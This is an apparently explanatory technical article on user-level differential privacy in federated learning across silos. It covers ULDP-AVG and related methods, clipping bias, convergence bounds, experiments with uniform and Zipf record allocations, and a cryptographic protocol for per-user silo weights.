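The variances of the noise from the S silos add up to σ²C², so the noise on the sum has standard deviation σC, which is again σ times the sensitivity. Because each silo adds only a share of this noise, the silos use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total to the server. Without it, the server could read each silo's message, and a user whose whole weight lay in one of five silos would have a noise multiplier of only about 2.2 in that silo's message.

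Dividing the sum by U gives the average over users, with noise of standard deviation σC/U per coordinate. The server also divides by S, which shrinks the updates and the noise by the same factor, and a larger η_g makes up for it. The next table uses σ = 5. Its last column assumes a network of 4,000 parameters, roughly the size of the one Kato and colleagues trained on credit-card data.

| Method and number of users | Noise per coordinate of the average update | Typical length of the whole noise vector |
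|---|---|---|
| ULDP-NAIVE, any number | 5C | 316C |
| ULDP-AVG, 100 users | 0.05C | 3.2C |
| ULDP-AVG, 1,000 users | 0.005C | 0.32C |
| ULDP-AVG, 10,000 users | 0.0005C | 0.03C |

The average update is at most C long in every row. Noise partly cancels between rounds, so over 100 rounds its length grows only about tenfold, while steady movement in one direction grows a hundredfold. That difference is enough to make ULDP-AVG usable with 100 users, but not ULDP-NAIVE, whose noise after 100 rounds is about 3,160C long while its total movement is at most 100C. The best C can differ between the methods, but tuning it is unlikely to close a gap this large.

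ULDP-SGD is the same method with less local work. Instead of training for Q epochs, the silo computes, clips and weights one gradient per user, and the server takes a single step using the noisy sum. The same sensitivity proof applies. Kato and colleagues recommend ULDP-SGD only where networks are fast, because it usually needs more rounds. McMahan and colleagues had argued for longer local training even inside a data centre, because larger updates stand out better against the noise and fewer rounds use less of the privacy budget. Both methods add computation because each silo must compute a separate update for each user in every round, although it still sends the server a single vector.

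### What ε depends on

Each round of ULDP-AVG is one use of the Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ, so the Rényi accounting formula for ε applies directly. Mironov proved that the privacy losses add up even when each round starts from the results of earlier ones. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) gives the conversion to an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee. For σ = 5, T = 100 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁵, with every user taking part in every round, the best order α is about 3.3. The total ε is then 10.7, of which 6.6 comes from the rounds and 4.1 from the conversion.

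The formula slightly overstates the loss. Under the exact rule in *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026), the whole run reveals as much as a single draw from one of two bell curves whose centres are μ = √T/σ standard deviations apart. Here μ = 2, and the exact ε is about 10.0. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which developed this measure, describes μ up to 0.5 as reasonable privacy and μ of 6 or more as almost none. At σ = 5 without sampling, μ stays below 0.5 for the first six rounds and reaches 6 after 900.

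Neither calculation uses the number of records, how they are divided among users or silos, or the number of users. For ULDP-AVG with σ and the number of rounds fixed, the distribution of records can therefore affect only the model's accuracy.

The noise can still depend on record counts indirectly, through the choice of the clipping bound C. McMahan and colleagues tune C by trial. They want it to exceed the length of nearly all updates, to avoid bias, but a larger C means more noise. Their algorithm splits each user's data into batches of fixed size, so with batches of ten, a user with 1,345 records takes about 135 steps per epoch, while one with 134 takes about 14. More steps tend to produce longer updates, and raising C to accommodate them adds noise for everyone. The ULDP-AVG pseudocode has one gradient step per epoch for every user, which weakens the link between record count and update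 length. The ε formula treats C as fixed in both algorithms and does not cover any privacy lost by tuning it on the private data.

### What the equal limit costs

In the Zipf example with 100 users, ordinary federated averaging would give the user with 1,345 records ten times the influence of the user with 134. Under ULDP-AVG, each user can supply at most 1 percent of the largest possible update. A contribution cap of 134 also gives users equal shares, but it discards 11,600 of the 25,000 records, whereas ULDP-AVG trains on all of them. The heavy user's extra records make their update more accurate without raising its maximum influence.

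Updates from few records are noisy even without the noise added for privacy. If the gradients of single records scatter around a user's true gradient with standard deviation s, the average over n records scatters with standard deviation s/√n. The standard deviation of an update from 134 records is therefore about 3.2 times that of an update from 1,345, yet both get the same weight.

The loss from weighting users equally depends on how skewed the record counts are. Suppose each user computes one gradient on all their records, nothing is clipped, and all records come from the same distribution. In the Zipf example with a = 0.5, an average that weights users equally has 1.25 times the variance of one that weights records equally, so the 25,000 records give the same precision as about 20,000 equally weighted records. With a = 1, the factor is 2.6 and the equivalent is about 9,500 records. Raising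 the privacy budget would not recover this loss, because it is separate from the privacy noise.

ULDP-AVG divides the data further by computing a separate update for each user in each silo. Under the second Zipf distribution that Kato and colleagues used, a user with 134 records has about 92 in one of the five silos and about four in the smallest. With equal silo weights, the update from those four records counts as much as the update from the 92.

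### How clipping moves the answer

Clipping also changes where training settles. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three clients and a model that is a single number x. The clients' losses are ½(x−4)², ½(2x−1)² and ½(6x+1)². Their sum is smallest at x = 0, where the gradients are −4, −2 and +6 and cancel.

Clipping at 1 turns these gradients into −1, −1 and +1, which no longer cancel. Training drifts to x = ½, where the second client's gradient is zero and the other two balance at −1 and +1. Clipping gives the third client's larger gradient, which pulls x back toward zero, no more weight than the first client's smaller one.

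| | One local step per round | Each client trains to its own optimum |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | x = 0 | x = 13/9 |
| Clipping at 1 | x = ½ | x = ⅔ |

The second column shows that clipping can also help. When every client trains to its own optimum, plain averaging settles at the mean of 4, ½ and −⅙, far from the true optimum at 0. Clipping limits the influence of the client at 4 and brings the result closer to 0.

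Zhang and colleagues then trained the image network AlexNet with clipping but no privacy noise, setting the bound at half the average update length. When clients' data were similarly distributed, clipping reduced accuracy by 0.19 percent on handwritten characters and 4.83 percent on small colour photographs. When the data were differently distributed, it reduced accuracy by 3.60 and 7.30 percent. The researchers attribute the small losses partly to clients' updates becoming similar in several popular network designs. If all updates have about the same length, clipping shrinks them all by about the same factor, and a larger learning rate can undo that.

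### The convergence theorem, term by term

Building on this analysis, Kato and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far ULDP-AVG stays from a solution. The quantity they bound is E‖∇f(x_t)‖², the expected squared length of the gradient of the overall loss f, averaged over T rounds. The gradient is zero at a minimum, and also at any other flat point. The bound is the sum of the following terms, with some symbols changed to avoid clashes:

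| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Distance from the starting point | S/(c·T·η_g·η_l·Q) · (f(x₀)/m − f*/M) |
| Local training, including heterogeneity | 5L²Q·η_l²·(v² + 6Q·h²)/(2c) |
| Random variation in gradients | 3M·L·η_g·η_l·v²/(2c·S²·U) |
| Privacy noise | L·η_g·σ²·C²·d/(2c·m·η_l·Q·S·U²) |
| Clipping bias | B₁ + B₂ |

Here η_l is the local learning rate, f* is a lower bound on the loss, d is the number of model parameters and c is a positive constant. m and M are the smallest and largest fractions of an update's length that clipping leaves, over all users, silos and rounds. The published theorem has S in the denominator of the first term, but the steps of the proof put it in the numerator, as does the convergence rate that Kato and colleagues derive from the theorem.

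The first three terms are the ordinary error of federated averaging, with each user-silo pair as one participant. The first shrinks as training goes on. In the second, v² measures how much a user's computed gradient varies around its true value, and h² measures how much the true gradients differ between user-silo pairs. The h² part is the heterogeneity term, and it grows with the square of the number of local epochs. It arises because each participant drifts towards its own optimum during local training, as in the second column of the example above. The third term comes from random variation, which averages out as users are added.

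The fourth term comes from the privacy noise. With everything else fixed, it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of users, so going from 100 users to 1,000 divides it by 100. It rises with the size of the model and the square of the clipping bound. If η_g increases with the square root of the number of users, as Kato and colleagues suggest, the same increase in users divides the term by only about 32. They point out that this matches DP-FedAvg with U participants.

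To define the clipping bias, let r_{s,u} be the factor by which ULDP-AVG actually multiplies a user's update in a silo, which is the weight w_{s,u} times the fraction that clipping leaves. Let r̃_{s,u} be the factor that the user's expected update would receive, and r̄ the average of r̃_{s,u} over all user-silo pairs. Then

B₁ = G²/(c·m·U·T) · Σ_t Σ_s Σ_u E[ |r_{s,u} − r̃_{s,u}| + |r̃_{s,u} − r̄| ],

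where G is the maximum length of any gradient. B₂ has the same form with squared differences and an extra factor of (3/2)·L·η_g·η_l·Q. The first difference comes from randomness in local training, and it disappears if each user computes gradients on all of their records at every step. The second measures how unequally the algorithm scales different users' updates. Neither more rounds nor more users removes it, because the division by U and T only turns the sums into averages. Kato and colleagues use this term to motivate unequal silo weights, but the best weights depend on gradient lengths that nobody knows in advance.

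*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that this kind of error floor is real for DP-SGD and not a weakness of the proof. If single gradients have standard deviation s, clipping at C leaves an error of order min(s², s⁴/C²) that no step size can remove. This error is likely to be larger for users with few records, because averages over fewer records vary more.

### Assumptions and limits of the theorem

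The theorem requires small enough learning rates. It also assumes that gradients change smoothly, at a rate of at most L, that the variances v² and h² have finite bounds that hold for every user in every silo, and that no gradient is longer than G.

The third assumption, that no gradient exceeds G, removes much of the difficulty, because Q local steps can then move a model by at most η_l·Q·G. If C were set to that value, no update would be clipped, and with equal weights the bias terms would vanish. McMahan and colleagues introduced clipping because neural networks generally have no such limit known in advance. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) criticises the wider literature on private distributed training for relying on bounded gradients or on settings in which clipping never takes effect, and points out that clipping can prevent convergence even without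 noise. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) lists the standard analysis of DP-FedAvg among those that need bounded gradients. Newer methods, including the one in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026), can do without the assumption, but their guarantees do not transfer to ULDP-AVG because they are different algorithms.

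The proof also has a gap, because it divides each round's progress by r̄, which changes from round to round, and then adds up the rounds as if the intermediate losses cancelled. They cancel only if r̄ stays constant, as it does when clipping never takes effect.

The larger problem for studying skewed records is that the theorem contains no record counts. The proof treats f as a plain average over user-silo pairs, so a silo where a user has four records counts as much as one where another user has 900. A model can converge perfectly on that average and still do badly on the average over records, which a test set drawn from the pooled data measures. The two averages coincide if all records come from the same distribution. Record counts can enter the theorem only through v² and h². Those limits must hold for every user, so the users with the fewest records may determine them.

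An upper bound also can't rank two methods or two ways of spreading records, because the true error may be far below either bound. This bound doesn't describe runs of realistic length either. The learning rates that Kato and colleagues choose to match the speed of ordinary federated averaging satisfy the theorem's conditions only after about 9·S·U·Q rounds, if clipping is rare. With five silos (S), 1,000 users (U) and one local epoch (Q), that is 45,000 rounds, and by then ε would exceed 1,000 at σ = 5.

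*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) observed that DP-SGD often worked well with small clipping bounds, although existing analyses predicted poor training.

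## What did experiments with uniform and Zipf-shaped records find?

The convergence theorem for ULDP-AVG contains no record counts, so only experiments can show how uneven records affect the method. Kato and colleagues compared ULDP-AVG with the alternatives on four public datasets, assigning records to users either evenly or by Zipf's law. Under both allocations, per-user clipping gave the best combination of accuracy and privacy in most settings. Contribution caps were more accurate in one setting and reached a reasonable ε in another, and both settings had many users with few records each.

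### The datasets and models

Creditcard is a table of card transactions in which the model must detect fraud, and MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits. HeartDisease and TcgaBrca come from FLamby, a benchmark of medical data for cross-silo training, in which each record already belongs to a particular hospital. On HeartDisease, the model predicts whether a patient has heart disease. On TcgaBrca, it predicts how long breast cancer patients will survive and is scored by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that it puts in the right order of survival. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

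| Dataset | Training records | Silos | Users | Average records per user | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditcard | about 25,000 | 5 | 100 or 1,000 | 246 or 25 | about 4,000 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 5 | 100 or 10,000 | 600 or 6 | about 20,000 |
| HeartDisease | about 490 | 4 | 50 or 200 | 10 or 2.5 | under 100 |
| TcgaBrca | about 850 | 6 | 50 or 200 | 17 or 4 | under 100 |

Every private run used σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and most curves are averages of five runs. Besides ULDP-AVG, ULDP-SGD and ULDP-NAIVE, Kato and colleagues ran ULDP-AVG-w, which gives more weight to silos where a user has more records, and non-private federated averaging. For ULDP-GROUP-k, they tried caps of 2, 8, the median number of records per user, and the maximum, which discards nothing. They chose which records to keep so that as few as possible were discarded. This choice depends on private data, and the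 reported ε doesn't cover it.

### How the records reached the users

The experiments used artificial users. For Creditcard and MNIST, the uniform allocation scattered records evenly over users and silos, and the Zipf allocation used exponents of 0.5 across users and 2.0 across silos. Kato and colleagues justified these exponents by saying that each person's records are more concentrated in a few silos than records overall are concentrated in a few people, but they cite no data for this.

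In the medical datasets, the hospital holding each record was fixed, so the experiments could only choose which user each record belonged to. The uniform allocation assigned each record to a random user, regardless of hospital. Under the Zipf allocation, the number of records per user again followed a Zipf distribution with exponent 0.5. Each user had 80 percent of their records in one randomly chosen hospital and the rest spread over the others.

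The hospitals' sizes make that second rule hard to satisfy. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of faulty or hostile participants in hospital collaborations, lists the HeartDisease training records as 199 in Cleveland, 172 in Hungary, 85 at a US veterans' hospital and 30 in Switzerland. If each hospital were the main one for a quarter of the users, each would need about 120 records. The Swiss hospital has only 30, so many users must have had a different split.

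TcgaBrca's training loss compares patients with one another, so it cannot be computed from a single record. Kato and colleagues therefore required every user in a silo (here, a hospital) to have more than two records there. With 200 users and about four records each, a typical user can appear in only one silo, so those runs barely test the situation ULDP-AVG was designed for, in which one person has records in several silos.

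### How hard each setting was

The table below gives two quantities that help explain the results: the number of records the heaviest user holds, which largely determines how much utility a cap loses, and the noise in ULDP-AVG. Both are calculated from the published settings, with the Zipf counts taken from the rank formula. The last column gives the typical length of the noise vector in the average update at σ = 5. The average update itself is at most C long.

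| Setting | Heaviest user, uniform | Heaviest user, Zipf | Noise length, ULDP-AVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditcard, 100 users | about 285 | about 1,320 | 3.2C |
| Creditcard, 1,000 users | about 40 | about 400 | 0.32C |
| MNIST, 100 users | about 660 | about 3,230 | 7.1C |
| MNIST, 10,000 users | about 17 | about 300 | 0.07C |
| HeartDisease, 50 users | about 17 | about 38 | under 1.0C |
| HeartDisease, 200 users | about 7 | about 18 | under 0.25C |

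Switching from a uniform to a Zipf distribution gives the heaviest user about 2 to 18 times as many records but doesn't change the noise in ULDP-AVG. MNIST with 100 users is the hardest setting for ULDP-AVG because it has few users and the largest model. HeartDisease with 50 users is easier than Creditcard with 100 because its model is so small.

### Accuracy and ε, dataset by dataset

Kato and colleagues published their results as curves by training round, without a table of final values, and describe the differences in words.

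On Creditcard, ULDP-AVG and ULDP-SGD reached competitive accuracy at a small ε, and ULDP-AVG did so in fewer rounds. ULDP-NAIVE had low accuracy. ULDP-GROUP-k was reasonably accurate but needed a much larger ε. Non-private training learned faster than ULDP-AVG and ended at a higher accuracy, so privacy both slowed training and lowered accuracy in these runs.

The order was the same on MNIST, except that ULDP-AVG converged noticeably worse when there were just 100 users and each had images of only two digits. This problem was much smaller with 10,000 users.

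On HeartDisease and TcgaBrca, ULDP-AVG was again competitive, ULDP-SGD was slower, and ULDP-NAIVE was far behind. Small gaps between the HeartDisease curves mean little because the test set has only 254 records, so the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about 2.7 percentage points. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* also reports a spread of 2.7 points over five random seeds, around a non-private accuracy of 74.8 percent.

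The published formula for ε is the same for ULDP-AVG, ULDP-SGD and ULDP-NAIVE and does not depend on record counts. The plotted ε therefore reaches 10.7 after 100 rounds for all three methods, on every dataset and under both allocations, although the true ε for ULDP-NAIVE is higher.

The methods ranked in broadly the same order under uniform and Zipf allocations, but Kato and colleagues do not state how much accuracy ULDP-AVG lost under Zipf compared with uniform. The clearest effect they describe is that ULDP-AVG with equal silo weights performed much worse than ULDP-AVG-w under the Zipf allocation.

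Calculations from the record allocations show that the capped method discards more records under skew when the cap is set at the median. With uniform allocation, it discards about 3 percent of the Creditcard records with 100 users and 8 percent with 1,000. With Zipf allocation, it discards about a third in both cases. Setting the cap at the maximum avoids this loss, but the guarantee must then cover a user with 1,320 records instead of 285.

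### How to read the ε of the capped runs

The ε curves for ULDP-GROUP-k contain two errors, one that makes ε too high and one that makes it too low. The group-privacy rule works only for powers of two, so Kato and colleagues calculated ε for the largest power of two below the actual cap, to show that even a lower bound was large. A cap of 1,320 is treated as 1,024, and the uniform median of 246 is treated as 128, about half the true group size.

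The conversion then overstates the privacy loss. Ganev and colleagues explain that a conversion that uses only the final record-level guarantee can combine worst cases that never occur together in any one mechanism, so no actual dataset and procedure may be able to reach the resulting bound. The overstatement becomes extreme for large groups. With the settings of the earlier pre-experiment, the Rényi rule gives an ε of several billion for 256 records, while a direct calculation gives roughly 14,000. Neither value offers any protection, so the overstatement changes nothing for heavy users, but it does matter for small caps.

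### Where capping was more accurate

On Creditcard with 1,000 users and the uniform allocation, ULDP-GROUP-k was more accurate than ULDP-AVG, whether its cap was set to the median or the maximum. Kato and colleagues think this is probably because ULDP-AVG splits the data so finely. Each user has about 25 records over five silos, so a typical local update in ULDP-AVG uses about five records, while a silo under ULDP-GROUP-k trains on nearly 5,000 records together.

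Splitting the data by user would be harmless if every user took a single gradient step and nothing were clipped, because the average of the users' gradients would be close to the gradient of the whole silo. The damage must therefore come from clipping, which distorts the average when users' updates are widely scattered, or from taking several local steps on a handful of records, which overfits them. Noise is a less likely cause, since ULDP-AVG had a tenth as much noise with 1,000 users as with 100.

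Another possibility is that the capped method learned more per round, because DP-SGD can take a step for every batch. Running ULDP-AVG without noise, and then without clipping, would have distinguished between these explanations, but Kato and colleagues don't report doing this.

The higher accuracy came with almost no privacy. The user with the most records in this setting had about 40, and a group size of 32 already gave an ε of about 2,100 in the pre-experiment. The comparison still shows that ULDP-AVG loses accuracy for reasons other than the noise, and that this loss can appear even when records are spread evenly.

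### Where capping was private enough

The other exception is MNIST with 10,000 users, where a cap of k = 2 gave a reasonably small ε under both allocations. Kato and colleagues say this happens when users have very few records and silos have many. They suggest that ULDP-GROUP-k could be the better choice if every user has only one or two records.

The second condition matters because of sampling. If a silo holds n records and draws batches of B, each record enters a batch with probability γ = B/n. The privacy loss of one step grows roughly as γ², and one pass over the data takes 1/γ steps, so the loss per pass is roughly proportional to γ and halves when the silo doubles in size with B fixed.

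As an example of how much this helps, suppose each silo draws batches of 64 and makes one pass over its kept records in each of 100 rounds, with σ = 5 and MNIST allocated uniformly to 10,000 users. The tighter accounting in the last column tracks how many of a user's records land in the same batch.

| Cap | Records kept | ε by the group rule | ε by tighter accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 33% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
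| k = 8 | 95% | 12 | 5.9 |

ULDP-AVG has an ε of 10.7 after 100 rounds. Under these assumed batch sizes, a cap of 8 records per user would keep nearly all the data, and it would give a stronger guarantee than ULDP-AVG only with the tighter accounting. The original comparison used the looser rule, so it probably understates how well caps work for users with a few records. Even with the tighter accounting, caps still discard many of the records of heavy users. The same cap keeps about 82 percent of the records under the Zipf allocation, and it would keep about 1 percent with 100 users holding 600 records each.

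The medical datasets don't meet the second condition. The silo with the largest privacy loss sets the guarantee for everyone, and a batch of ten would be a third of the Swiss hospital's 30 records. Kato and colleagues found a very large ε for the capped method on these datasets, even though users had as few as 2.5 records on average.

### What the design cannot separate

The total number of records in each dataset was fixed, so raising the number of users lowered the number of records per user by the same factor. On Creditcard, going from 100 to 1,000 users cut both the noise in ULDP-AVG and the size of every user's local dataset by a factor of ten. Less noise helps utility, but smaller local datasets hurt it. The experiments show only the combined effect, so they don't show what would happen if a bank's existing customers each made ten times as many purchases. Keeping the users fixed and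 deleting records at random would have shown this.

Random assignment also makes users unrealistically alike. A real cardholder's purchases resemble each other, but here one user's transactions vary as much as those of strangers. In the medical data, each record describes a different patient, so a "user" with 17 records is really 17 people. Random assignment isolates the effect of record counts, but it makes ULDP-AVG look better than it should, because that method does worse when users differ. It also makes caps look better, because discarding a heavy user's records causes no bias when everyone's data look the same. The two-digit version of MNIST is the only exception.

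The experiments used only one level of skew, and it was mild. They don't show whether ULDP-AVG keeps its lead when one person holds a quarter of the records, as in Epasto and colleagues' news data, or how quickly its accuracy falls as the Zipf exponent rises.

The models were also very small, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A network with ten million parameters would need about 50,000 users to have the same relative noise as the Creditcard model has with 1,000 users. Most of these runs had far too few users for a modern image or language model.

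Kato and colleagues tuned the learning rates, the clipping bound and the number of local epochs separately for each method. That is fairer than using one setting for all, but the results depend on how thoroughly they searched, and ε does not include the privacy loss from the search. They also ran everything at σ = 5, so the accuracy at a small ε is only available from an early round, which favours methods that learn quickly. Reaching the same ε with more noise over more rounds might rank the methods differently.

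### Studies with real users

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on records with real identities in several silos. Among the nearest work, Kaiser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments used real patients, but they used a single central dataset and didn't test a method that clips a patient's whole update.

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compares the same two approaches, a cap with group privacy and user-wise DP-SGD, for fine-tuning language models outside federated learning. At each step, user-wise DP-SGD draws a batch of users, samples several records from each, averages each user's gradients and clips the average. It draws new records each time, so it limits how many of a user's records count in one step without permanently discarding the rest. It can also handle long texts with no natural division into records by sampling passages at random. User-wise sampling is possible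 here because one party can see all of a user's data, which is not so when separate hospitals hold the data.

*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule to the Enron corpus, a collection of real company e-mails, grouped by user. The method uses private data to learn how to weight several public datasets for training. At each step it takes a fixed number of e-mails from each sampled user, or all of them if the user has fewer, and clips the user's average gradient, so heavy e-mailers cannot dominate an update. However, the private step learns only the mixture weights, which is much easier under noise than training a whole model, so the results are weak evidence of how ULDP-AVG would perform on the same people.

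## How should a user's influence be divided among silos?

The simplest way to set a user's silo weights in ULDP-AVG is to make them equal, but this works badly when most of the user's records are in one silo. Weights proportional to the user's record counts work better, but computing them can reveal how many records the user has in other silos.

### Any weights that sum to one give the same ε

The sensitivity proof for ULDP-AVG requires only that each user's weights sum to one. At σ = 5, ε is therefore 10.7 after 100 rounds, whether a user has a weight of 0.2 in each of five silos or a weight of 1 in one of them.

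The weights may also depend on the user's own records, because removing a user removes their weights and updates without changing anyone else's weights. The proof would fail if a user's weights depended on other people's records, for example if each silo's weight were its share of all records.

The equality also relies on secure aggregation. If the server could read each silo's message, a user with weights w₁ to w_S in S silos would have only the protection of a noise multiplier of

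σ / √(S · (w₁² + … + w_S²)).

With equal weights, this is still σ. With σ = 5 and five silos weighted 68, 17, 8, 4 and 3 percent, it drops to about 3.1, and ε against the server would be about 19 after 100 rounds. Secure aggregation therefore matters more when the weights are unequal.

Marathe, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, studied silos that trust neither the server nor each other, so each silo must protect its own people. They proved that in the worst case a person's privacy losses add up across silos, as they do across rounds. If five silos each limit a person's influence to C, each needs √5 times as much noise to compensate. The noise on the total is then 5σC and the person's influence is at most 5C, the same noise-to-influence ratio as in ULDP-AVG with equal weights.

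### What equal weights waste

Under equal weights, a user whose records all lie in one of S silos contributes at most C/S, because the other silos have no update to send for that user. The noise is still scaled to a contribution of C, so the user has a fifth of the influence that the noise allows for with 5 silos, and a fiftieth with 50. A larger global learning rate doesn't help, because it increases the noise too. If all users were in this position, training with 5 silos would need five times as many users to make up the loss.

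Some of this waste occurs even without skew. A user with 25 records spread uniformly at random over 50 silos has records in only about 20 of them, so about 60 percent of the user's weight goes unused.

A user with records in every silo doesn't lose weight this way, but equal weights give too much of it to poor estimates. Under the Zipf split with exponent 2 over five silos, a user with 134 records has roughly these counts:

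| Silo, by the user's record count | Share of records | Records | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 68% | 92 | 20% |
| Second | 17% | 23 | 20% |
| Third | 8% | 10 | 20% |
| Fourth | 4% | 6 | 20% |
| Smallest | 3% | 4 | 20% |

Suppose that all records come from the same distribution, each silo computes one gradient and nothing is clipped. If the gradient of a single record has variance v, the average over n_s records has variance v/n_s, and the user's combined update has variance

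w₁²·v/n₁ + … + w₅²·v/n₅.

Weights proportional to record counts reduce this variance to v/N, where N is the user's total number of records. This is the minimum for weights that sum to one. Equal weights give about 3.2·v/N, so the user's 134 records are only as informative as 42 properly weighted records.

Clipping changes the comparison between equal weights and record-count weights. Suppose the user's true gradient has length 1, the clipping bound C is 1.5, and the gradient of a single record typically lies at a distance of 10 from the true gradient. The update from 92 records is then about 1.4 long, so clipping doesn't affect it. The update from four records is about 5.3 long and mostly random, and clipping shrinks it to 28 percent of its length. After clipping, the combined update retains about 55 percent of the true gradient with equal weights and 85 percent with record-count weights.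 Relative to the retained gradient, the sampling variance under equal weights is now only 1.5 times as high as under record-count weights, because clipping has shortened the noisiest updates. But the privacy noise is the same in both cases, so record-count weights also make the retained gradient 1.6 times larger relative to that noise.

### The ULDP-AVG-w rule

ULDP-AVG-w sets each weight to the silo's share of the user's records:

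w_{s,u} = n_{s,u} / N_u,

where n_{s,u} is the number of records of user u in silo s, and N_u is the user's total over all silos. A user with records in one silo gets a weight of 1 there. Every user's weights still sum to one, so heavy and light users keep the same maximum influence.

Kato and colleagues derive the rule from the clipping bias in their convergence theorem, which they want the weights to minimize. They reason that a gradient computed from many records is usually closer to the average and so should get more weight.

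These weights are labelled "opt" in the formula, but the reasoning behind them is described as a heuristic, and the rule does not minimise the bias. If clipping never takes effect, equal weights make the bias zero, and any other weights make it positive. In the example with 134 records, switching to record-count weights lowers the random-variation part of the bias from 0.45 to 0.15, summed over the five silos, but raises the unequal-scaling part from 0 to 0.97. The theoretical bias therefore increases, even though more of the true gradient is kept.

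The theorem leads to this answer because its target is the plain average over user-silo pairs, so any unequal scaling of the pairs counts as an error. When all records come from the same distribution, unequal scaling causes no such error. The variance calculation is therefore a better justification for ULDP-AVG-w than the theorem.

That calculation assumes that every record is equally informative, which can be far from true. An intensive-care unit may hold hundreds of nearly identical readings from one week of a patient's illness, while a family doctor holds twenty varied records from ten years. ULDP-AVG-w would give the intensive-care unit almost all of the patient's influence.

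The best weights depend on how much the user's data varies between silos. Suppose each silo's records deviate from the user's overall pattern by a random amount with variance b, which collecting more records in that silo does not reduce. The variance of a silo's update is then b + v/n_s, where v is the variance from a single record and n_s is the number of records in the silo, and the best weights are proportional to 1/(b + v/n_s). In the example with 134 records, equal weights beat record-count weights once b exceeds about v/18, the variance of an average of 18 records. At b = v/10, the best weights are about 33, 25, 18, 13 and 10 percent, which is much closer to equal than to the record-count weights of 68, 17, 8, 4 and 3 percent. Choosing the best weights requires an estimate of b, and estimating it from private data would use some of the privacy budget.

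### Results with 5, 20 and 50 silos

Kato and colleagues compared ULDP-AVG and ULDP-AVG-w on the Creditcard data with 5, 20 and 50 silos, under both the uniform and the Zipf allocation. They measured test loss, the average error on transactions not seen in training. Under the Zipf allocation, ULDP-AVG-w had a much lower test loss than ULDP-AVG, which uses equal weights, and the gap grew with the number of silos. They attribute the growth to ULDP-AVG's weights, which all shrink as silos are added.

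The allocation rule makes this explanation plausible. With exponent 2 and 50 silos, a user's largest silo holds about 62 percent of their records but gets only 2 percent of the weight under ULDP-AVG. With 5 silos, it holds 68 percent of the records and gets 20 percent of the weight. When records are allocated uniformly across 5 silos, a user with 250 records has about 50 in each, so the two methods use nearly the same weights.

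ULDP-AVG-w also converged much faster than ULDP-AVG on the other datasets. Faster convergence reduces privacy loss as well as training time. If the better weights let a model reach the same accuracy in 50 rounds instead of 100 at σ = 5, ε would be 7.1 instead of 10.7.

The experiments favour record-count weights because they assign records to silos at random. This makes a user's records similar across silos, and record counts give the best weights in that case. Real hospitals and card companies hold different kinds of records about the same person, so the advantage may be smaller for them. The comparison also leaves out intermediate rules, such as splitting a user's weight equally among the silos that hold their records. Testing that rule would show how much of the gain comes from using influence that would otherwise be wasted on silos without the user's records, and how much comes from better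 averaging.

### Why the weights reveal record counts

To calculate the weight n_{s,u}/N_u, a silo needs N_u, the user's total number of records across all silos. Every silo could send its per-user counts to the server, which would return the weights, but this would reveal to the server how many records each person has at each institution.

Silos can also learn about a user from the weights. A clinic with four records of a patient and a weight of 0.03 can work out that the patient has about 133 records in total. If the weight is 1, the clinic can infer that the patient has no records at other silos. ε doesn't cover either inference, because it limits only what the trained model reveals. According to Kato and colleagues, adding noise to the counts doesn't solve this, because a user may have any number of records, so the sensitivity is unbounded.

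Encryption helps, but standard methods don't quite fit the problem. With Paillier encryption, anyone can add encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by a known one without decrypting anything, but nobody can divide by an encrypted number. Ordinary federated averaging avoids this division because all clients share one total. In *EncCluster* (2024), a method that compresses and encrypts model updates, each client multiplies its values by its own record count before encrypting them, and the division by the overall total happens after the server has combined them. This doesn't work in ULDP-AVG-w because each user has a different total and the server sees only a sum over all users, so it can't divide each user's contribution by that user's total.

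### Computing the weights privately

Kato and colleagues designed a protocol that combines Paillier encryption with secure aggregation and blinding, which hides a number by multiplying it by a secret random one. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a very large public number, so dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. The first two steps take place once, before training:

1. The silos agree on a secret random number r_u for every user. The server passes on their encrypted messages but cannot read them.
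2. Each silo multiplies its count n_{s,u} by r_u and adds random masks that cancel when the server sums the messages from all silos. The server obtains r_u·N_u, which tells it nothing about N_u without r_u, and computes the inverse, 1/(r_u·N_u).
3. In each round, the server encrypts this inverse and sends it to the silos. The encryption is necessary because the silos know r_u and could otherwise calculate N_u.
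4. Each silo multiplies the encrypted inverse by r_u, by n_{s,u} and by every coordinate of the user's clipped update. The blinding number cancels, leaving an encrypted update with the weight n_{s,u}/N_u. The silo adds up the results for its users and includes its share of the Gaussian noise.
5. The silos mask their encrypted totals so that the server can decrypt only the sum over all silos.

Multiplying by the inverse of N_u gives the right answer only if N_u divides the number being multiplied. The silos therefore also multiply by the least common multiple of all whole numbers up to a limit on the records per user, and the server divides by that multiple at the end. In Kato and colleagues' example, the limit is 2,000 and the multiple has up to 867 digits. It has to fit inside the modulus, which has about 925 digits at their 3,072-bit setting.

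So the protocol brings back a limit on record counts, although ULDP-AVG itself has none. On MNIST, with 100 users and the Zipf allocation, the user with the most records holds about 3,230, which would require a modulus of roughly 4,700 bits. Silos could avoid needing such a large modulus by counting records in blocks of ten, which would make the weights slightly less accurate.

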